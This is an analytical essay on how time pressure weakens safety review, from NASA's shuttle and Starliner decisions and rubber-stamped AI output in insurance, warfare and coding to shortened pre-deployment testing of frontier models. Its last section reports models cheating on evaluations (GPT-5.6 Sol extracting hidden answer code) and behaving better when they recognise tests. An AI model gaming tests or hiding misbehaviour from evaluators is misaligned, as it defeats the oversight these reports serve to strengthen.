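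Columbia took off on January 16, 2003, and 82 seconds later a large piece of foam hit its left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day but couldn't see the damage. NASA staff made three separate requests for the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The accident investigation board counted eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. According to Vaughan, managers blocked the requests because the engineers had not gone through the proper channels. Photographing the wing would also have meant turning the shuttle, which could have lengthened the mission and delayed a later launch.

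To get pictures of the damage to Columbia, engineers had to show that the pictures were "mandatory", which was nearly impossible without first seeing the damage. They instead used a computer model, although the piece of foam was 400 times larger than the standard piece in the model's database. The model didn't predict a fatal burn-through. On January 24 a manager summarized the results aloud to the mission's management team, whose members asked no technical questions. The minutes left out the foam strike. On January 29 NASA accepted an offer of military pictures, but only if taking them didn't interfere with anything else, and nobody took any before Columbia broke up during its return on February 1.

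The board concluded that the target date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam, but it also pointed out that ambitious schedules are often a sign of a healthy institution. The strongest evidence of this influence is that Linda Ham, who led the management team, mostly asked about the foam because of what it meant for the next launch. On January 21 she wrote that the earlier argument for flying with the problem "was lousy then and still is", but she didn't conclude that Columbia was in danger.

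The repetition supports Vaughan's account. The board's agreement with her isn't independent confirmation, though, because she worked on its staff and largely wrote its chapter comparing the accidents. Two more weeks of review would not have helped if managers still refused to collect the one piece of evidence that could have changed their minds.

### Independent engineers and formal dissent

After Challenger, the commission told NASA to create a safety office with its own funding and authority over every safety team in the agency. NASA created the office, but Vaughan recounts that each space centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director and were funded by the programmes they were supposed to check. Later budget cuts reduced their numbers. Safety staff attended Columbia's management meetings but raised no objections.

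The Columbia board made 29 recommendations, 15 of them conditions for flying again, and called for an independent engineering authority, as Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. The authority would be responsible for technical requirements and every waiver decision, but not for cost or schedule, and headquarters would fund it directly. Under this arrangement, Mulloy would have had to persuade an engineer whose budget didn't depend on the launch before his launch constraint could be waived.

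An authority with no responsibility for the schedule also has little reason to care about the harm from delay. In the NASA volume that contains Vaughan's chapter, the political scientist La Porte warns that organisations can become too preoccupied with safety. He argues that NASA fails if the shuttle never flies, just as it does when a shuttle crashes.

NASA also gave people who can't support a decision a formal way to dissent. Under its project rules, the two sides set out the facts together, and the question goes to the next level of management and, if necessary, up to the head of the agency. With this process in place, a dissent on January 27, 1986, would have taken the concerns about the O-rings past Marshall to managers who later said they had not known about Thiokol's objections.

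A formal route for raising problems depends on somebody filing an objection, so it is little use to people who have already decided that raising the problem isn't their job. During Columbia's flight, the engineer Robert Daugherty simulated landings with two flat tyres. He sent his favourable results to a wide group of colleagues but showed the worst ones only to his managers and a few engineers.

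### Starliner

NASA faced a similar decision in 2024 with Starliner, a capsule Boeing built to carry astronauts to the space station. It launched on June 5 with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams aboard for a mission of eight to 14 days, but several thrusters failed as it approached the station. NASA and Boeing deliberated for months, then sent the capsule home empty. The astronauts stayed on the station and returned in a SpaceX capsule nine months after launch (Michigan Public, 2026).

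This time NASA rightly required proof that the spacecraft was safe, rather than proof that it was unsafe. NASA couldn't show beforehand that Starliner's thrusters would work, so the crew waited. Starliner landed safely, so the astronauts would probably have survived in it, but that doesn't make the decision wrong. The decision was also much easier than the one about Challenger, because the astronauts had somewhere safe to stay and another vehicle to bring them home. We can't tell how much the reforms contributed.

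NASA's decision to launch Boeing's Starliner with a crew looks poor. In February 2026 NASA published a 311-page investigation that classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which also includes the Challenger and Columbia accidents. The investigators found cultural problems and gaps in the testing meant to qualify the hardware for flight, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026). Independent engineers can't make up for tests that a contractor never ran. The investigators also found serious weaknesses in how NASA oversaw Boeing, as Wattles reported in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’*.

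Starliner was also subject to outside pressure. NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, said that the aim of keeping two companies able to carry crews had influenced engineering decisions, according to Particle's *NASA Releases Starliner Test Findings, Declares Type A Mishap*, an automated news summary. There was a good safety argument for that aim. The Challenger commission had blamed reliance on a single launch system for "relentless pressure" to fly more often, in a passage reprinted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*. Having two companies let NASA refuse to bring the crew home in Starliner, but wanting to keep Boeing as one of them seems to have made NASA too willing to launch Starliner.

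### How AI releases differ

Shuttle launches were scheduled to the minute, and NASA asked everyone for objections shortly beforehand. An AI company can choose when to release a model, so its launch date is usually more like the one for Node 2, which NASA chose and could have moved. That should make delay easier. But because the model is deployed internally first, there may be no single moment when somebody has to ask whether it is safe to go ahead.

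AI faults are also harder to specify. NASA's engineers could measure erosion in thousandths of an inch and compare it with a design that allowed none, and they still persuaded themselves to accept it. Nobody has an equally exact design for how a language model should behave. If a model deceives its testers in two percent of trials, and the previous one did so in one percent and caused no known harm, developers can easily come to treat the new rate as normal. A stop rule can guard against this if somebody outside the launch team decides on exceptions. Embedded evaluators might one day make those decisions, though developers currently decide what access they get. OpenAI's rule that work stops if nobody clears a serious alarm puts the burden of proof back on the people who want to continue.

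Commercial competition makes deliberation and review harder to sustain. Thiokol feared losing its contract, but NASA could ground the shuttle for more than two years after each accident without another agency taking over its missions. An AI developer that stopped for that long would fall several model generations behind, while its competitors kept releasing models, perhaps with the same fault.

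## People approving AI output faster than they can read it

People who use AI at work can run short of review time even without a deadline, because the software produces output for approval faster than they can read it. An organisation can then truthfully say that a human approved every item, even if each approval took a second. This has happened in health insurance and reportedly in war, and it is increasingly happening in software, where AI now writes much of the code.

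### A hundred hours for 300,000 claims

In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, published figures from the internal records of Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes per request, the same work would have taken 50,000 hours, or about 150 doctors working full-time for the two months.

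The system behind these refusals, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), was a simple algorithm that, unlike a language model, did not learn from data. Cigna's staff listed the tests and treatments the company would accept for each illness, and a computer flagged claims that didn't match the list. Doctors then signed the refusals in batches. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took ten seconds.

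Cigna had previously paid many of these claims without looking at them, because a proper review could cost more than the claim. The list changed the default from payment to refusal, so a patient who did nothing now lost money. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would turn down 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save $2.4 million. It added the test. Cigna expected only about 5 percent of patients to appeal against a PxDx refusal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, did appeal when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. An outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test.

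Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped create the system, said it refused only claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. He argued that reading each one would mean hiring many more doctors, which makes medicine more expensive for everyone. If specialists have carefully debated which tests suit which illnesses, a tired doctor reading each file may indeed add little. But a list of approved tests can't account for unusual patients. The refusal letters also said the test was not medically necessary and carried a doctor's signature, so patients would reasonably assume that the doctor had read their file.

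Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody was denied care because reviews took place after treatment. It also disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In court it called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx was an "algorithm", though software that checks claims against a list is one in the ordinary sense.

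The lawsuits have not settled who is right. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed part of one case and let the rest continue. He removed three patients from the main claims about PxDx because Cigna had produced evidence that the system never handled their bills. California law allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The judge reasoned in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm. At that stage he had to assume the patients' allegations were true, and Courthouse News pointed out that such a ruling doesn't decide the merits.

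By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The trial date was November 30, 2027, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). A similar case was under way in Connecticut. If the judge's reasoning survives the trial, a law that specifies only who must decide could also come to require that this person have enough time to decide.

### Targets in Gaza and Iran

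In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Israel's army was using a system called Lavender to choose people to kill in Gaza. According to *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024), which summarised their account, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled known militants, and at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. The army reportedly knew that Lavender was right only about 90 percent of the time.

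The best-known figure, 20 seconds of review per target, comes from one officer describing their own habits, as reproduced in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024). Some later articles, such as +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, attribute it to several officers. The officer used the time mainly to check that the target was male. Even done perfectly, this check would miss most of the errors, because a man whom Lavender had wrongly marked as a militant would pass it. If a tenth of the 37,000 people marked were mistakes, about 3,700 were at risk from an error that the check wasn't designed to find.

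The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied the central claim, telling the Guardian that it used no AI system to identify terrorists and that the "system" was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and officers to assess the likely harm to civilians each time. The IDF did not say how long these examinations took. The rules and the officer's account could both be accurate if officers under pressure didn't follow the rules. Another Israeli intelligence officer had said that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that the IDF had used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but that outsiders can't fully test the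 claims without access to its systems.

The pace was even higher in 2026. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and suggests targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that this was ten times as many as was possible before Maven. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

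Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, said that AI had cut work from hours or days to seconds, but that a human always made the final decision (Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). The military has not published review times, and they can't be calculated from the rate of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, because many teams can work at once and prepare targets in advance. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor (2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*) that operators' review windows were "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow.

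One of the sites hit on the first day was a girls' school in Minab, where the attack killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's count. The Pentagon has not released its findings, but in September American media reported that its investigators blamed faulty intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the fullest details. The site had once been military, but satellite photographs from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database. Some of Cooper's staff expected Maven to flag out-of-date information. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting faults in it.

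Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* had earlier reported that the initial rush to blame AI was mistaken. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because people let the records go out of date and other people then trusted software to flag them. An officer with 20 seconds would have had no chance of finding the 2019 note, but one with an hour might have opened a recent photograph. There was time to do so because the target was a building. The military argument for speed is strongest for a missile launcher that may drive away within minutes, and much weaker for a fixed site that planners have had on file for years.

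The number of reviewers was also falling as the number of targets rose. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm, which called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, ended in 2025. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the team at Cooper's command shrank from ten people to one. Looking at every target may never have been that team's job, but if ten people had divided 13,000 targets among themselves over 38 eight-hour days, they would have had 14 minutes for each target, while one person would have had 84 seconds.

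### Code that nobody has time to read

Software companies usually require a second programmer to read each code change before it goes into use. The reader looks for bugs and security holes, and also learns how the program works. The practice suited teams whose members wrote code about as fast as their colleagues could read it.

Suppose a company has ten reviewers who each spend six hours a day on reviews and take 20 minutes per change. Together they can review 180 changes a day. If AI doubles the number of changes to 360 a day and the team doesn't grow, reviewers can halve their time to ten minutes per change, leave half the changes unread, or keep to 20 minutes and let the queue grow by 180 changes a day. After two weeks of a growing queue, a new change would wait ten working days for review. If the manager doesn't choose, reviewers will probably spend less time on each change, because a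 shallow review is harder to notice than a growing queue.

Early data suggest that companies got both slower review and less reliable software. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineers' work, studied more than 10,000 developers in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more changes, but their review time rose by 91 percent and bugs per developer rose by 9 percent. *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a survey of nearly 5,000 technology workers by Google's DORA research programme, linked AI use to faster delivery but also to less stable software. Neither study can prove that AI was the cause, since teams that adopt AI early may differ in other ways.

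Another company, CodeRabbit, compared 470 changes to open-source programs in December 2025 and counted about 1.7 times as many problems in those written with AI. CodeRabbit sells an automated reviewer, so it gains if people worry about AI code. Models have improved a good deal since then and probably make fewer mistakes per change. The total number of mistakes can still grow if the number of changes rises faster than the error rate falls.

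In a January 2026 survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, 96 percent of developers did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48 percent said they always checked it before submitting it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, published the same month, Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who used an AI assistant scored 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those who worked by hand, and the gap was widest on questions about finding faults. This resembles the capability trap, because a company that saves time by letting AI write everything may later have staff who are worse at review.

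Google DeepMind's AI wrote most of its production code by October 2026, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. A person can steer a change without reading the resulting code, however, and a programmer who tells a model what to build may be a poor judge of whether it has also built something else.

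### Automation bias

Giving reviewers more time doesn't help if they just agree with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too much. Reviewers may accept a wrong answer, or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Cooper's staff may have made the second mistake when they expected Maven to catch old intelligence.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how wrong AI suggestions affect radiologists. They gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. Experience helped somewhat, but even the most experienced radiologists, doing their ordinary work, fell from 82 percent to 46 percent.

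Training may not be enough either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases with advice from a language model. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI that covered checking its output. Doctors who got sound advice scored 85 percent on average, while those who got advice with errors planted in three cases scored 73 percent.

It is less clear how much time pressure adds to this. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate how much of a tissue sample was tumour, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7 percent of cases it led them to abandon a correct judgement. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. This is only one small study, but it suggests that giving reviewers more time will not by itself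 eliminate automation bias.

A reviewer who always ignored the machine would avoid automation bias but, in many jobs, make more mistakes. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts need to know when to question a recommendation. This is hard when the machine is usually right, because someone who finds one error in 200 items gets little practice at finding errors and little reward for looking.

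Asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the machine's, as Rosbach and colleagues did, at least shows when the machine has changed someone's mind. Managers can also plant known errors to check whether reviewers are paying attention. Airport X-ray software, for instance, shows screeners false images of weapons. An insurer could add claims it knows are valid to each batch of proposed refusals, and a doctor who signed the whole batch would probably not have read them.

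### Spending scarce reviewer hours

The simplest remedy for hurried approval is to cap how many items each person may approve. In the software example, a cap of 18 changes a day per reviewer would protect the full 20 minutes for each one. It would also expose the shortage of reviewers, because the other 180 changes would pile up until somebody hired more reviewers or wrote less code. But the delay can be serious if the backlog contains a security fix or a sick patient's claim. A cap also can't ensure that reviewers use their time well.

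Reviewers can use the same hours better by sampling according to risk. Suppose 60 of the day's 360 changes affect payments, passwords or safety. Reviewers could spend half their day on these, at 30 minutes each, and the other half on 90 of the remaining 300, chosen at random, at 20 minutes each. They would miss most individual faults in the ordinary changes, since each change has a 30 percent chance of being read. But if a model makes the same mistake in ten of them, the chance that reviewers read at least one is about 97 percent, and they can then search for the rest.

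The scheme depends on sorting changes correctly by risk. Planners who thought the Minab site was a military base would have had no reason to put it in the high-risk group, unless the age of the intelligence counted as a risk. Checking a random sample guards against such mistakes only where the organisation can tolerate missing some errors, which is easier to accept for a button's colour than for a missile strike. When decisions kill people or can't be undone, it is better to approve fewer of them in a day.

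### Catching mistakes after approval

Software companies also cope with unread changes by limiting the damage from mistakes. In a trial rollout, often called a canary release, a change goes to perhaps one percent of users first. If crashes or errors rise above a preset level, software automatically withdraws the change.

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers' Windows computers at once, without a trial rollout, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't help the machines that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike then promised to release such updates in steps. A trial rollout would almost certainly have caught this fault, because it appeared immediately. But a trial could easily miss a rare fault, just as Pfizer's vaccine trial was too small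 to reliably detect myocarditis. It could also miss a slow leak of private data, which might not raise the error count at all.

An error budget connects results like these to the pace of later releases. Google's engineers popularised the method in *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016). A team agrees in advance how often its service may fail. If it promises that 99.9 percent of requests will succeed and receives a million requests a month, 1,000 may fail each month. While some of the budget is left, the team can release as fast as it likes. Once it has used up the budget, it stops all releases except urgent fixes until the service is reliable again.

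This stop rule suits teams whose AI writes more than they can read, because it slows them down when quality drops without requiring anyone to win an argument against the launch. It also gives the people who want speed a reason to care about review. But it works only if failures are small, frequent and countable, and if managers don't waive it whenever it would stop them, as NASA did with the launch constraint on Challenger's O-rings. It should not be used where even one failure is unacceptable, such as the bombing of a school.

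Even there, counting mistakes afterwards is useful. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was that nobody would check the answer afterwards, and that this mattered more than whether a human or a machine had made the decision. Without such checks, a military can't know whether its AI makes targeting better or worse. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), one of the few attempts to find out, examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm.

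### AI as the reviewer

AI could also help review the output it produces. An AI reviewer can look at all 360 changes within minutes and doesn't get tired. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) found that people working with an AI critic caught more faults in code than people working alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones than the critic did by itself. In response to Minab, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Software that compared every proposed target with a recent photograph might well have detected the football pitch at Minab.

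An AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the output, especially if they are the same model. If each misses 10 percent of faults independently, only 1 percent get past both, but the second check adds nothing if they miss the same faults, and people may relax because there are now two checks. Automated tests can also miss problems. In March 2026 METR asked maintainers of open-source programs to judge AI-written changes that had passed a standard benchmark's tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half. Those changes came from older models, but the result suggests that code can pass tests and still be unfit to use. AI reviewers are probably most useful for clearing easy cases and pointing people to doubtful ones, as long as people also read a random sample of what the AI has cleared.

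### The European duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the most prominent legal attempt to keep human sign-off from becoming a formality. It requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or banks use to judge whether someone can repay a loan, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

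Article 14 sets no minimum time per decision and no limit on how many decisions one person may approve. This is sensible in a law that covers so many uses, since ten seconds may be enough for one decision and far too short for another. But regulators and courts must then decide when oversight is too quick to be effective, much as the Californian judge had to. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since a 20-hour course seems to have done little to protect the doctors in Pakistan from it. A second reviewer may help more, if neither reviewer copies the other.

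The duty was supposed to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed it to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Supporters of the delay argued that companies couldn't comply before the technical standards were ready. Critics answered that people would go longer without protection from systems already making decisions about them.

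Even after Article 14 takes effect, it would probably not cover any of the cases above. The Act exempts military systems, and ordinary coding assistants are not on its high-risk list. PxDx would probably fall outside the Act's definition of AI, because people wrote all of its rules.

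## Shrinking test periods before AI model releases

The developer of a frontier model determines how long testers have before its release, because it chooses both the release date and when testers get access. Testers reportedly had about six months with OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Two years later, some testers of OpenAI's o3 had less than a week.

### The record since GPT-4

Both figures come from an April 2025 Financial Times report based on interviews with eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside. They said they had "just days" for tests that would normally get several months, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a reposted news article. One tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

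The Washington Post described a similar squeeze in July 2024. OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date for GPT-4o, and the staff who tested it for catastrophic risks compressed their work into one week. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before those tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the Post. A member of the preparedness team said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed". OpenAI denied cutting corners and promised to allow more time in future.

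Evaluators and developers have since published more exact dates. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists many of them and is the source for most of the figures below.

| Model | Release | Tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Several testers | About 6 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI's preparedness team | 1 week |
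| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| o3 | April 2025 | Some testers | Under 1 week |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
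| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

The list has gaps because many developers publish no dates, and it may contain errors because Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and the compiler checked only some of it. A tester who gets access seven days before a launch may also have fewer than seven days to work.

Test periods dropped most sharply right after GPT-4. Since then they have varied between a few days and about three weeks, without a steady decline. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release, about the minimum that the European Union's code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations. METR's head, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that the increased access had allowed a more meaningful evaluation than with past models. But in July 2026 some testers said in Axios' *The people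 testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they were getting days where they once had weeks.

Testing time fell between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but by less than the common comparison of six months with one week suggests, because the two figures measure different things. GPT-4's six months covers the whole period in which people could try the model. GPT-4o's week covers one set of tests for catastrophic risk, and outside experts had been attacking unfinished versions since early March, about two and a half months before the launch. That is still less than half the time GPT-4 had, for a model that could do more, including hold a spoken conversation.

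### How much a week of testing finds

Testers reportedly found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months. A simple formula gives a feel for what a shorter period would miss. Suppose that testers take 60 days on average to find a certain kind of fault, and that on any day they are equally likely to find it if they haven't already. The chance that they have found it after *t* days is

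P = 1 − e^(−t/60)

This gives an 11 percent chance of finding a given fault after 7 days of testing, 39 percent after 30 and 95 percent after 180. If a model had 20 such faults, testing would find about two in a week and 19 in six months.

The 60 days is only a guess based on the GPT-4 story, and a single report can't establish an average. The formula also assumes that the model stays the same and that testers work equally hard every day. It underestimates the chance of finding obvious faults, which testers find in an hour. It may overestimate the chance of finding subtle ones, since testers who spend their first week learning how a new model behaves might have almost no chance of finding one then.

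If the formula is roughly right, extra time helps most when the test period is short. A second week raises the chance of finding the fault by about ten percentage points, while another week after six months raises it by about half a point. A second week is therefore much easier to justify than a seventh month, particularly if delaying the release does harm.

More staff or computing can replace some of the missing time. If testers can divide the work, doubling their effort cuts the average to 30 days and raises the chance of success within a week to 21 percent. To reach 95 percent in a week, they would need about 26 times the original effort. That may be possible for automated tests, such as thousands of exam questions or attempts to get past a model's safeguards, because computers can run them at the same time.

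It won't work for a study in which novices spend weeks learning laboratory methods with a model's help, and it won't help much when testers have to understand one odd result before they can design the next test.

### Changing versions and unfinished assessments

Testers with little time often have to work on a checkpoint, a saved version of a model that the developer may still change. METR published a timeline of its tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. METR received an early checkpoint on November 4, 2025, and another on November 7. On November 11 it learned that the second checkpoint was final. On November 12 it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR collected almost all of its published results after this warning and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14.

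METR still concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, and it had other evidence to support this. But most of the two-week evaluation had passed before the warning about the bug came. The same mistake would have been much less disruptive in a longer evaluation.

Testers also need time to get a model to perform at its best. After three weeks with o3 and a smaller model, METR said it had used only simple agent scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task). It expected more effort to produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. A hurried capability test is therefore likely to make a model look less dangerous than it is.

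Sometimes the evaluator can't reach a conclusion in time. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people, received its first checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, twelve days before the model's February 5 release. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model without one. Whatever its other reasons for going ahead, the default at the deadline was to launch.

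Testers also need to report findings while the developer can still act on them. If the tests of GPT-4o revealed anything alarming, OpenAI planned to launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. This was a good arrangement because the company could act on bad results without missing its launch date. But the preparedness team warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results, and advisers who have barely read them are unlikely to call for the earlier version.

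Outsiders can rarely tell whether developers act on what evaluators find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published at Harvard in November 2026, counts 179 findings of significant risk across 449 evaluation reports. For 154 of them, or 86 percent, the study found no specific public response in which the company credited the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems quietly, and the study doesn't measure whether lack of time explains the missing responses. Developers can hold a model back when they are worried enough, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

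### Why evaluators can't insist on more time

Companies mostly give outside evaluators access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios. He thought this led to both short testing periods and limited access. An evaluator who refuses a five-day testing period may get no access, and the company can ask another evaluator.

Access limits further reduce how much testing fits into a short period. Researchers told Axios that they often share one connection to the model with other testers, and that the developer limits how many requests it will answer. They soon reach the limit and can't run large tests before the release. A developer could quickly fix this part of the problem by raising the limit, without lengthening the test period.

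Good tests have also become expensive. The company EquiStamp was asked to build a harder cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find serious, unpublished software flaws. Its head, Chris Canal, said that buying information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea.

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given METR access to their models and let it use them for free. METR also signs confidentiality agreements. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR said it had changed no conclusions as a result of OpenAI's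 review. Although it needs OpenAI's cooperation for future evaluations, METR warned readers not to treat this one as "robust formal oversight".

METR relies partly on information from the developer. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that it had not trained the model in ways that would encourage the model to hide relevant information. METR assumed this was true and said it had not checked. Two weeks is too short to investigate a company's training methods, even if the company would allow it.

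### Models that cheat and recognise tests

The models are also getting harder to test, so evaluators need more time to learn as much as they did before. METR's main measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at about 2 hours 40 minutes if cheating counted as failure and 3 hours 50 minutes if it counted as success, and reached the same conclusion with either figure.

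Seven months later, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR didn't consider any of its figures robust, so it judged the model's abilities partly from OpenAI's own test scores and the general trend. A few more days with the same tests would hardly have helped, because METR needed tasks that the model couldn't cheat on.

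Models can also notice that they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) put the rate of this awareness at 1 to 2 percent in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6 percent in some experimental models. When researchers suppressed it, covert harmful behaviour increased. Hobbhahn runs Apollo, which sells this kind of expertise, but Chan and METR have described the same difficulty.

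A clean test result is hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI noticed, because OpenAI would then probably notice worse behaviour too. If a later model misbehaves much less, METR might be more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator can't tell whether a model behaves better or hides its misbehaviour by giving it questions and tasks for a week, and would need access to the company's internal systems to find out.

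### How developers defend shorter tests

OpenAI's main defence is that automation lets it test faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told the Financial Times that the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. The point about automation is at least partly right, because software can repeat in one night the testing that took people weeks in 2022, and can do so for every new version.

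But automated tests mostly look for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and the dangers discovered late in GPT-4 were presumably not among them. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had done some of its most demanding tests only on older models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. In these tests, experts give a model extra training on a subject such as dangerous biology to see how much a determined attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI replied that no common standard required such tests and that it documented its methods openly.

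A developer could support the claim about automation by publishing which tests it ran on which version, and when. It could also have outsiders plant faults in a model and count how many the automated tests catch.

OpenAI also says that the checkpoints it tests are nearly identical to the models it releases. A former technical employee told the Financial Times that testing checkpoints instead of the final model was bad practice. Evaluators could easily settle this disagreement by repeating a sample of their tests on the released model and publishing any differences, if the developer tells them exactly which version they tested earlier.

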